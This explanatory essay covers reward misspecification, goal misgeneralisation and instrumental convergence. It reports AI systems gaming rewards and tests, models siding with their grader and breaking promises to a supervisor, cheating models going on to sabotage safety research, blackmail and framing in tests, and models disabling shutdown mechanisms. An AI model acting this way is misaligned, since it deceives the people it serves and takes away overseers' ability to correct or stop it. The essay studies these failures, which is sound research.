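Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind collect examples of specification gaming. A copy of their list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has about 60 entries. The post that introduced it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, calls the category "somewhat vague" but says that it is meant for clear hacks, not just poor solutions. People submit cases because they are striking, so the list can't show how common each kind of failure is. Here are ten of its cases, sorted by what earned the reward:

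| Case | What earned reward | What the system did | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer robot | Touching the ball | Vibrated against the ball | Subgoal |
| Program repair (files) | Output that matched a file of correct answers | Deleted the file and output nothing | Measurement |
| Robot hand | A human judge's approval of its grasp | Hovered between the camera and the object | Measurement |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Speed, with a penalty for hits on its bumpers | Drove backwards, because it had no rear bumpers | Measurement |
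| Program repair (sorting) | Output in sorted order | Output an empty list | Component |
| Line-following robot | Staying on the track | Reversed along a straight stretch | Component |
| Evolved creatures | Speed | Twitched to build up errors in the physics | Simulator bug |
| Aircraft landing | Low estimated forces | Created forces so large that the simulator recorded zero | Hard to sort |
| Lego stacking | Height of the red block's bottom face | Flipped the block over | Hard to sort |
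| Text generator | A reward whose sign a coding error had reversed | Wrote obscene text | None of these |

Like the bicycle that circled its goal, the soccer robot could repeatedly collect the reward for a useful step. Both program-repair cases involve a tool called GenProg, and Weimer described them in 2013. Deleting the answer file made a false reading possible, and protecting the file would have prevented it. The empty list was a different problem, because an empty list is in sorted order. The reward left out the requirement that a sorting program keep all the items.

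The twitching creatures did travel fast in their simulated world, whose physics was faulty. The aircraft case also involved a bug, but that bug made the reading false. A case can belong under both "simulator bug" and one of the other labels, because "simulator bug" describes how a system got its reward and the other labels describe what the designer rewarded.

In the Lego example, how to classify the red block's height depends on why the designer rewarded it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the reward as an incomplete description of the outcome, and suggest adding that the red block should be the right way up and in line with the blue one. On that reading, height is one component of the outcome. But lifting the block is also a step towards stacking it, and its height could be a sign that the arm had picked it up.

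The text generator doesn't belong under any of the headings. While reorganising some code, its developers accidentally reversed the signs of the reward and of a penalty that normally kept the text close to natural language. The model therefore learned to write fluent text with the opposite of the intended sentiment. The mistake was in the code, so a better proxy wouldn't have helped.

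## What the difference predicts about learned goals

A system trained on a correct reward can still learn to pursue something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misspecification, in which a developer or user gives a system an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. The loops and the tampering described so far mostly begin with a faulty proxy reward. But a learned goal, meaning whatever a trained system actually pursues, can be a subgoal or a measurement even when the reward function rewards neither.

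### Why the reward doesn't settle the goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that pursues doors and an agent that pursues red things earn the same reward. The two behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

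Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion that training uses the base objective. A trained system may itself search for actions that score well on some criterion, and they call that criterion its mesa-objective. In *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a post based on the same work, they write the relationship as one search inside another:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

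Training adjusts a set of numbers, θ, which produce a policy, π_θ. It picks the θ whose policy scores highest on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that score only through the policy, so training can't separate two mesa-objectives that produce the same policy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity" when the two mesa-objectives also lead to very different behaviour outside training.

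Alex Turner has argued that reward itself is an unlikely learned goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target* summarizes the resulting dispute with the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. When a coding agent earns reward for fixing a bug, training strengthens the steps that found the bug. This doesn't automatically make the agent want reward, any more than it makes the agent want the file names it read along the way. The agent could come to pursue reward if thoughts about reward were already guiding its actions, because training would then strengthen those thoughts too.

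Some of the disagreement is about what "target" refers to. A learning algorithm searches for policies that earn more reward, so reward is the algorithm's target. The policy it finds may have a different target, or none.

Turner's argument is also weaker for language models than for agents that learn a game from scratch. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner has since accepted this.

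*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists several rival predictions about powerful systems, including that they will pursue reward, have a patchwork of habits that depend on context, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each prediction rests partly on the fact that a system with that motive would behave in ways that training rewards. High reward in training is therefore weak evidence for any one prediction over the others.

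### Two cleaning robots

Hubinger and colleagues use "proxy alignment" for a system that does well in training because it pursues a stand-in for the base objective. They illustrate it with two robots trained to keep a floor clean.

The first robot's goal is to sweep a dusty floor as many times as possible. Sweeping makes the floor clean, so the robot scores well in training. If it can later scatter the dust back onto the floor, it will, because it can then sweep again. Hubinger and colleagues call this side-effect alignment, since the clean floor is a side effect of the robot pursuing its goal.

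The second robot's goal is to increase the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, it cleans the floor only because that is the easiest way to get dust. This is instrumental alignment. If the robot later finds a potted plant, it may vacuum up the soil instead.

The two causal chains run in different directions:

sweeping (learned goal) → clean floor (base objective)

cleaning the floor (base objective) → dust in the vacuum cleaner (learned goal)

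The sweeping robot has adopted one of the designer's instrumental goals, since sweeping is a subgoal for anyone who wants a clean floor. The term "instrumental alignment" sounds as if it describes this robot, but it refers to the one whose goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner. That dust is an effect of cleaning, so a designer could use it as a measurement.

Calling both goals "proxies" obscures what each robot will do wrong. The sweeping robot still has to clean floors, even if it dirties them first, while the dust-collecting robot may never clean the floor again. Moving the potted plant out of reach could get the dust-collecting robot back to cleaning, but it wouldn't stop the sweeping robot from scattering dust.

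Hubinger and colleagues cover both cases with one causal graph. In training, some quantity X raises both the learned goal and the base objective. For the sweeping robot, X is the learned goal itself, and for the dust-collecting robot, X is the base objective. X can also be a third thing. Suppose a robot's learned goal is the hum of its own motor. X is then running the vacuum cleaner, which produces the hum and cleans the floor, so the robot cleans well until it finds a way to run the motor without moving.

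Another of their robots aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans because it mistakenly believes that picking up dirt destroys it. Cleaning never actually serves the robot's goal, but the robot treats it as a means until it learns what happens to the dirt. To predict which means a system will use, we therefore need to know what it believes about causes as well as what the causes are.

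### The button and the lamp

In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The base objective depends only on the lamp. An agent that pursues light and one that pursues button presses will both press the button as often as they can.

In the training data, the high reward arrives with the light and not with the press, so someone who studied the timing could work out that the reward depends on the lamp. But training selects agents by their behaviour, and these two agents behave identically. A subgoal can therefore become a learned goal even though the reward function doesn't reward it, whereas in the cases that Marklund and colleagues describe, the reward function does reward the subgoal.

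One reason to expect this, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that learned proxies save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, but a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Evolution has in effect already done it, and training could do the same for a machine. The saving is larger in complicated environments, which also contain more possible proxies. Penalising a system for slow computation could make learned proxies even more likely.

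This argument applies better to subgoals than to measurements because it requires a fairly stable causal relationship between pursuing the proxy and achieving the base objective. Pursuing a measurement reliably serves the base objective only while the system has no easier way to raise the measurement. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect systems to learn subgoals, and less reason to expect them to learn to pursue measurements, at least if they can tamper with those measurements. But it is an argument about efficiency and doesn't show that trained networks contain such goals.

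### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in neural networks trained by reward. They adapted several games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Their agents typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

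In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the far right. In the test, Langosco and colleagues put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

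The reward function was correct throughout. This agent scored badly on the reward it had trained on, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored well by going in circles.

The agent earns the reward by touching the coin, and the end wall contributes nothing to it. The agent had to run right during training only because the designers had put the coin at the end of the level. The end of the level is therefore not a means to the coin in the way that a key is a means to opening a chest.

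Saying that the agent went to the wrong place leaves open whether its goal was to reach the wall or to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. This was surprising because the critic, the part of the agent that estimates how much reward will follow, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin usually was in training. A visible coin made no significant difference to those estimates. The actor, the part that chooses moves, had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level, so the agent's learned goal depends on which part we examine.

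When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. The habit was harder to remove in a maze game, where the agent had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. In the test, it went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers let the cheese's position vary within a region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Going towards the corner would still have brought it close to the cheese, so the mistake did little harm.

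*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training is vulnerable to learning a proxy when the situations that separate it from the true goal are rare enough. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs right loses at most 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 of reward per level on average, which may be too small to affect training. The paper proposes instead minimising the agent's regret, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward, in the situation where that gap is largest. In a level with a misplaced coin, the gap can be the full 10, however rare such levels are. The paper also proves that training which comes close to minimising this worst-case regret is robust to the problem.

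### More keys than chests

Another of these games tests a real subgoal, collecting keys. It is the source of one of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's examples, the agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for. There were twice as many chests as keys in training but twice as many keys as chests in the test, so at most half of the test keys could be of any use.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detour earned nothing and delayed the reward from the remaining chests, under a scoring rule that made later rewards worth less. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

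Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than it opened chests. This is goal misgeneralisation again, but unlike the end wall in CoinRun, the keys had been a cause of the reward.

### Removing the usefulness and breaking the correlation

These experiments suggest two tests for finding out what a system has learned to pursue.

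A tester can check whether a suspected goal is a subgoal by making it useless and seeing whether the pursuit stops, as it did for the shopper with the car keys. The agent in the maze kept collecting keys after they stopped being useful, so it was no longer treating them only as a means.

To test whether a system is pursuing something that merely accompanied the reward, the tester breaks the correlation between the two and sees which one the system follows. Moving the coin and using the permeable wall both do this. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it was following colour more than shape. Nothing in training had indicated which feature mattered, so neither choice was wrong.

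The first test works only if the system can tell that what it is pursuing is no longer useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this test on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The model had to move through a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in all 100 attempts. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

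The fall from 100% to 17% suggests that the model mostly treated the key as a means. The remaining 17% is harder to interpret, because the model may have been drawn to the key for its own sake, or it may have guessed that a key in a maze must be needed for something, especially as the prompt explained what keys do. Only about 3% of its moves were wrong, so the 75% describes few moves. In another grid with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key than without it (71.4% against 75.5%), but with about a hundred attempts of each kind, this difference could easily be chance.

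These results come from a general-purpose model that was following instructions and had not been trained for the experiment on mazes full of useful keys. They show more about how to run the test on a language model than about how training affects one.

### Language models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the CoinRun problem with multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A in the biased training set, and the models learned to pursue that position instead of the correct answer, even though none of the training data was false. Further training without the bias reversed the change, but unevenly.

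Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, asked whether a model follows the wishes of its users and developers or those of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. The two usually agree, so ordinary behaviour doesn't show which one the model follows. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain way of writing code and the developers prefer the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

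gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, developer wants f)

where R is how often the model's code has the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The second authority is there to prevent a false result. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model that wanted to please its users might assume they shared that taste and change its code for their sake. This seemed to happen in early trials with a single authority.

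The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader on matters of coding style, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without it. This is how often each version broke the promise:

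| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before seeing any of the documents as in the 87% condition. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty earned reward.

This is good evidence that the later model followed the grader, and it counts against any version of Turner's argument in which models never come to care what earns reward. But it doesn't show that the model pursued approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't distinguish a model that values approval as an end from one that seeks it for another reason, such as to protect its current goals from modification. Breaking the correlation can't tell these two models apart, because both follow the grader.

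Removing the usefulness of approval might show whether a model seeks it as a subgoal. A model that seeks approval only to avoid modification should lose interest once it believes the grader can no longer affect what happens to it. Reading the model's reasoning is a poor substitute for this test. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports reasoning with so many layers of "they would want me to think" that it fits nearly any interpretation.

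### Goals and reflexes

A system that keeps doing something after it has stopped being useful may want to do it for its own sake, or may do it out of habit. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), nostalgebraist distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes", which stay the same whatever the evidence, from "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to it. The irritating stylistic habits of Anthropic's model Fable are an example of the reflexes. A user can convince Fable that a turn of phrase doesn't work on them, and Fable can explain why, but it still has great difficulty stopping.

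A reflex therefore looks like a final goal in the usefulness-removal test. A tester can tell them apart by blocking the system's usual way of getting the thing and seeing whether it finds another. Langosco and colleagues use a similar comparison to define goal misgeneralisation. A policy counts as an example only if it earns low reward in the test and pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does. They checked this on paths they constructed in a grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.067 for a path that moved at random until it met a memorised route.

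nostalgebraist thinks that the undesirable habits people meet in everyday use are nearly all reflexes, and that flexible pursuit appears mainly when a task looks as if someone will grade it. One of Højmark's co-authors disputed this in the comments, pointing to the study's evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. nostalgebraist already accepted that evidence. It comes from coding and honesty tests on checkpoints without safety training, so it doesn't settle what happens in ordinary use.

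### Whether goals divide into means and ends

Richard Ngo, the lead author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, objects to the division itself and draws an analogy with genes. A plant's chlorophyll genes hardly ever change, because they came early and so much now depends on them that they are hard to replace. Later genes also tend to support them. We could therefore make some good predictions by calling the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and saying that the plant's other genes exist to pass them on, but chlorophyll has no special status in evolution.

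Ngo thinks that human values develop in the same way. We start with a few values and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies of their own. On this view, we can describe a person's goals by saying which ones control which others and which are easiest to replace, without sorting them into means and ends.

One reply in the same discussion is that means depend on beliefs in a way that ends don't. Someone who eats spinach only because they think it is healthy will stop if they learn that it isn't, but learning this gives someone who eats it for the taste no reason to stop. The belief can also be false, which would make eating spinach for health a mistake, but liking spinach can't be mistaken in that way. Another reply is that people work for decades in jobs they never come to love, although Ngo's account might lead us to expect that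 they would.

The replies show that some goals are clearly means and that using a strategy for a long time doesn't always turn it into an end, but they leave open that a goal could be partly both. For example, someone who took up running for their health may now also run out of habit and because they enjoy it, and would run less, but not stop, if it turned out to do them no good.

If Ngo is right, the usefulness-removal test still works, but its result is a number:

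persistence = rate of pursuit when useless / rate of pursuit when useful

The shopper who puts down the car keys has a persistence of 0, and GPT-OSS-20B had a persistence of 0.17 for the key in the grid. If strategies become more fixed with use, persistence should rise during training. Researchers could check this by repeating the test on successive versions of a model.

The difference between a subgoal and a measurement still holds for learned goals, because it doesn't depend on the system's psychology. Keys open chests whether or not the agent values keys, and dust in a vacuum cleaner doesn't clean a floor. But whether a system pursues something for its own sake becomes a matter of degree. Anyone who argues that a system will give up a subgoal such as power once it is no longer useful must therefore say how far the system has come to pursue that subgoal for its own sake.

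## What misspecified reward does and does not show about instrumental convergence

The best-known argument that AI systems will seek power treats power purely as a means. Steve Omohundro made the case in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal and chooses the actions it expects to advance that goal.
2. A few states, such as staying in operation and holding resources, make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations.
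3. The agent can work this out and can reach those states.
4. By the standard of its own goal, reaching them is worth what it costs.

If all four hold, agents with very different final goals will share some subgoals. Bostrom's list of such subgoals includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

The premises of the argument for instrumental convergence don't involve training, reward or measurement. Stuart Russell's short version of the argument, which Marklund and colleagues quote, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". A robot would have this reason to stay switched on even if a careful engineer had written the coffee goal by hand and nobody had measured anything.

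Bostrom's statement of the thesis leaves out the fourth premise. It moves from the claim that certain states would help with most goals to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. But a step can help without being the best thing to do. For example, buying a second coffee machine makes coffee tomorrow slightly more likely, but cleaning the first one might help more. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It finds that two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, don't support the dangerous conclusion.

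In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what follows if an agent's basic desires are random. Some biases remain, including one towards preserving those desires. Gallow found no bias towards acquiring resources, but one reader objected that the models couldn't have revealed one because they contained no action resembling resource acquisition.

### What most reward functions favour

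*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the instrumental convergence argument for reinforcement learning. It holds the environment fixed, varies the reward function, and examines what the best policy does.

Suppose an agent can switch off for good, or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. If only the long-run average reward counts, then only where the agent ends up matters. Let the rewards for the three outcomes be 5, 3 and 1, in some order. There are six ways to assign them, and switching off gets the 5 in two, so the best policy stays on in the other four. With nine rooms and ten different rewards, it would stay on in nine-tenths of the assignments.

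Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by taking any reward function and counting every version that results from swapping rewards between states. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The proof pairs each version that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger, obtained by swapping the smaller set's rewards with those of its copy.

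Shutdown leaves an agent with one outcome and rules out all the others it could have reached by staying on. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

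V(s) is the most reward an agent can expect from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent that has switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

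Seeking power isn't always optimal, even by this definition. In one of their examples, one road leads to three destinations, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first road gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal for two-thirds of random reward functions, because the destination with the highest reward is then one of the two it reaches more directly.

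The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also gives equal weight to every version of a reward function, whereas designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but say that they haven't proved that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### How a faulty reward enters the argument

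The theorem is about the reward the agent optimises, whether or not that reward matches the true one. The reward functions it counts include a perfectly specified one. Evidence that agents game measurements therefore neither supports nor undermines the theorem.

Misspecification matters at a later step, when someone argues that the agent's pursuit of power would be bad for us. An agent whose final goal fully matched ours might still gather resources, but only where we would want it to, and it would let us switch it off when that was best. The coffee robot is a problem because its owner wants other things besides coffee, including the ability to turn the robot off.

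Any kind of faulty proxy can create this mismatch if the agent comes to pursue it, and so can goal misgeneralisation under a correct reward. But the kind of proxy affects how useful power would be to the agent. The agent that sets off a sensor gets a reward of 20 per step. Once it can do this at every step, more resources can't raise its reward, so its only use for power is to keep people from repairing the sensor. In contrast, an agent whose goal is to reproduce as many bugs as possible can always use another computer to reproduce more.

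The fraction of shuffled rewards that favour staying on isn't the probability that a designer's mistake will make power-seeking optimal, because designers don't make mistakes by shuffling rewards at random.

### From a gamed test to seeking power

If a coding agent rewrites a test file to get full marks, that alone does not show that it would also resist being switched off. For that to follow, the agent must also have a goal that lasts beyond the task and that more power would help it achieve. If its only goal was to make this test pass, it achieved that by editing the file, and the goal gives it no reason to resist being switched off afterwards.

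Instrumental convergence and Goodhart's law are still somewhat connected. The essay *Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned* treats them as two classes of failure and traces both to reasoning about means and ends. On this account, they share a cause, but neither causes the other. An agent that is good at finding means may notice both the unlocked test file and the advantages of staying on. Gaming a test is therefore some evidence for the third premise, about ability, but little evidence about the agent's long-term goals.

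Another version of the inference relies on how behaviour spreads during training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere. For example, the models sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect in an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect and gave the model hints about two ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

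Jose and Stastny then tested the models in unrelated situations, two of which are relevant to power. In one, a model learns that a system for detecting misaligned AI is about to start running, and it has information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In the other, a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI a larger role. Models that had learned to cheat were more misaligned than models that hadn't, according to a score that combined these two tests with a broader automated audit.

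Telling the models in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case removed most of the effect. They still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never learned to. Researchers call this small change to the prompt inoculation prompting.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model spoke favourably of cheating afterwards, but it became more misaligned after learning to cheat, with training runs scoring between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment. In another experiment, documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, and models that learned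 to cheat then adopted those views.

These models all gamed the same kind of test for the same reward, so gaming alone doesn't explain the differences. The models' associations with cheating seem to have mattered more. This mechanism differs from instrumental convergence, in which an agent seeks power because it is useful. A model might frame a colleague to gain influence, or because training has made it behave like a villain in general. Repeating the test with nothing for the model to gain would help distinguish these two explanations.

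The effect also varies a lot between models. In an earlier replication, Golechha and colleagues found that open-weight models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned less consistently. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompts had no measurable benefit in that replication. In another experiment, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b learned a wide range of cheats and used some of them on new tasks. Their scores on tests for sabotage and similar behaviour stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitoring test, as it had before training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil didn't make them more misaligned.

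Researchers still disagree about why the results differ. Possible reasons include the choice of model, the variety of tasks and any earlier exposure the model had to documents about cheating. For now, someone who expects a particular model's cheating to spread needs evidence about that model or a similarly trained one.

### From useful power to power for its own sake

The second inference goes from a correlation between power and reward in training to the conclusion that the system wants power for its own sake. But reward may have accompanied power because power helped the system earn it. In that case, a system that sought power only where it was useful would have earned at least as much reward as one that always sought it, so the correlation can't show which kind of system training produced.

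The missing premise is that training made the system want power as an end, not just as a means. This could happen if power was useful in nearly every training task, or if always wanting it saved computation. The premise is about a particular system and its training, and we can check it with the usefulness-removal test.

The argument from Omohundro and Bostrom doesn't depend on this premise. Marklund and colleagues make the same point about self-preservation, where the usual worry is that staying on helps a system achieve many different goals. A system could therefore pass the test by giving up power whenever it was useless, and still seek a dangerous amount of it when it was useful.

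### Whether subgoals are friendlier than final goals

If power is only a means, an agent should stop seeking it when more power no longer helps. How soon that happens depends on what the agent gives up to get it. Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent that has a 10% chance of failing, and each extra server halves that chance. The first server raises its expected result by 0.05, the second by 0.025, the third by 0.0125 and the fourth by 0.00625. If getting each server also lowers its expected result by 0.01, the agent should stop at three. If someone else bears that loss and the agent doesn't care, it always has a small reason to take another.

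John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2025 that subgoals are safer in a second way, because they come with constraints. Someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts after the cake is done. But if they wreck the oven while getting cocoa, the cocoa is useless. Getting cocoa is only worthwhile if the other steps in the plan remain possible.

The constraints are broader in a restaurant, where a chef doesn't know what customers will order next and other chefs are working on other dishes. A chef who cares about the restaurant's success has a reason not to waste ingredients and to put the eggs back where colleagues will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish, so the chef should keep them available to everyone. In this setting, instrumental convergence gives the chef a reason to share resources instead of hoarding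 them.

Wentworth and Lorell then extend the idea to agents with different final goals. An AI that avoided interfering with the subgoals nearly everyone has would interfere with few people's plans, whatever their final goals. It would also try to be predictable and easy to inspect. They suggest building an AI that has only goals of this kind and no final goal, and propose research to make the idea precise.

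In the strongest reply, a commenter argued that the chefs all want the restaurant to succeed. Agents who know they share a final goal have reason to coordinate anyway, so the kitchen example is weak evidence about agents who don't. Wentworth and Lorell had acknowledged that the chef might happily harm a taxi driver in another city. The same commenter predicted that an AI with only convergent subgoals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. The response was that the AI would build these only where doing so didn't obstruct other plans, and would leave them available for others to use.

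That response assumes that other agents' plans matter. Another commenter observed that the rules that keep a kitchen usable for chefs do little to keep it liveable for cockroaches. Others pointed out that the constraints may fail once an agent is too powerful for anyone to obstruct, and that the purpose of war or policing is often to obstruct someone else's plans.

Wentworth and Lorell are right about subgoals within one plan, but a subgoal takes its constraints from the final goal it serves. A robot making coffee will avoid breaking the cups because it needs them, but it will avoid hurting the cat only if the cat matters to its final goal or could get in the way of the coffee. So if a faulty reward leaves something out of the final goal, the subgoals won't reliably protect it either.

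### Whether a rational agent would keep its goal

Keeping one's goals is the subgoal on Bostrom's list that matters most for repairing a misspecified reward. Developers who discover a mistake can correct it if the system doesn't protect its goals, but the first mistake may be hard to undo if the system does.

The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The argument relies on means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. According to the paper, she never fails to take a required means to a goal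 she holds at the time.

One critic replied that Marian's mistake comes on the first day. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she keeps that goal. Pressing the button is therefore a necessary means to something she wants at that moment. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that someone who fails to achieve a goal only after giving it up hasn't failed to achieve a goal they have.

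Other critics said that the answer depends on how an agent judges the future. Let V₀ be the standard by which it judges states today and Vₜ the standard it will have at time t. Two agents might maximise

Σ V₀(sₜ) or Σ Vₜ(sₜ)

The first agent judges every future state by its current goal. If it can make 10 paperclips a day for ten days, keeping its paperclip goal gives 100 paperclips, while switching to cakes after the first day gives 10, so it has a reason to keep the goal. The second agent judges each future state by whatever goal it will have then, so it would like to adopt one that is very easy to satisfy.

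The paper's defence is that it claims only that giving up a goal isn't irrational, without predicting what AI systems will do or denying that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Decision theory usually describes agents like the critics' first one, for which keeping a goal is an ordinary subgoal. At most, then, the timing problem shows that Bostrom's argument for goal preservation needs a premise about how the agent evaluates the future, and neither side's argument involves a faulty proxy.

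### Rewarding steps towards shutdown

Marklund and colleagues describe a case in which a faulty reward does give an agent a reason to stay on. Suppose people ultimately want the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutting down, such as saving its work, are then subgoals. If the agent receives proxy reward for these steps, it can keep collecting reward by always preparing to shut down and never doing it.

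For example, suppose each step of preparation gives a reward of 1, and shutdown gives a reward of 100 once, with nothing afterwards. Without discounting, an agent that prepares for 101 steps gets more reward than it would by shutting down immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, preparing forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as shutting down immediately. With any higher discount factor, the agent does better by staying on. If the agent maximizes average reward over an unlimited time, any positive reward for each step of preparation makes staying on better, because a single reward of 100 adds nothing to that average.

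Marklund and colleagues describe the agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That description fits if the agent is rewarded for being in a state where it is on and nearly ready to shut down, because being on is then part of what is rewarded. If the agent is rewarded for completing separate steps, staying on is still a means of getting the reward. In both cases, the incentive to stay on disappears if there is no reward for preparation. Russell's coffee robot would still have a reason to stay on, because that reason comes from its goal of fetching coffee.

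A related proposal deliberately makes shutdown the agent's final goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend this in *Shutdown-seeking AI* as a promising approach to safety. For such an agent, staying on is no longer useful in the usual way. The main objection, which goes back to 2015, is that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem isn't so serious. But anyone who trained such an agent by rewarding progress towards shutdown could end up with the case that Marklund and colleagues describe.

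*The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even when the agents must give up something they value to do so. These results don't depend on a faulty measurement.

### Models that resist shutdown in tests

Some language models do interfere with shutdown in experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled or evaded the mechanism to finish the task.

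The rates differed greatly between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally set a model's general rules.

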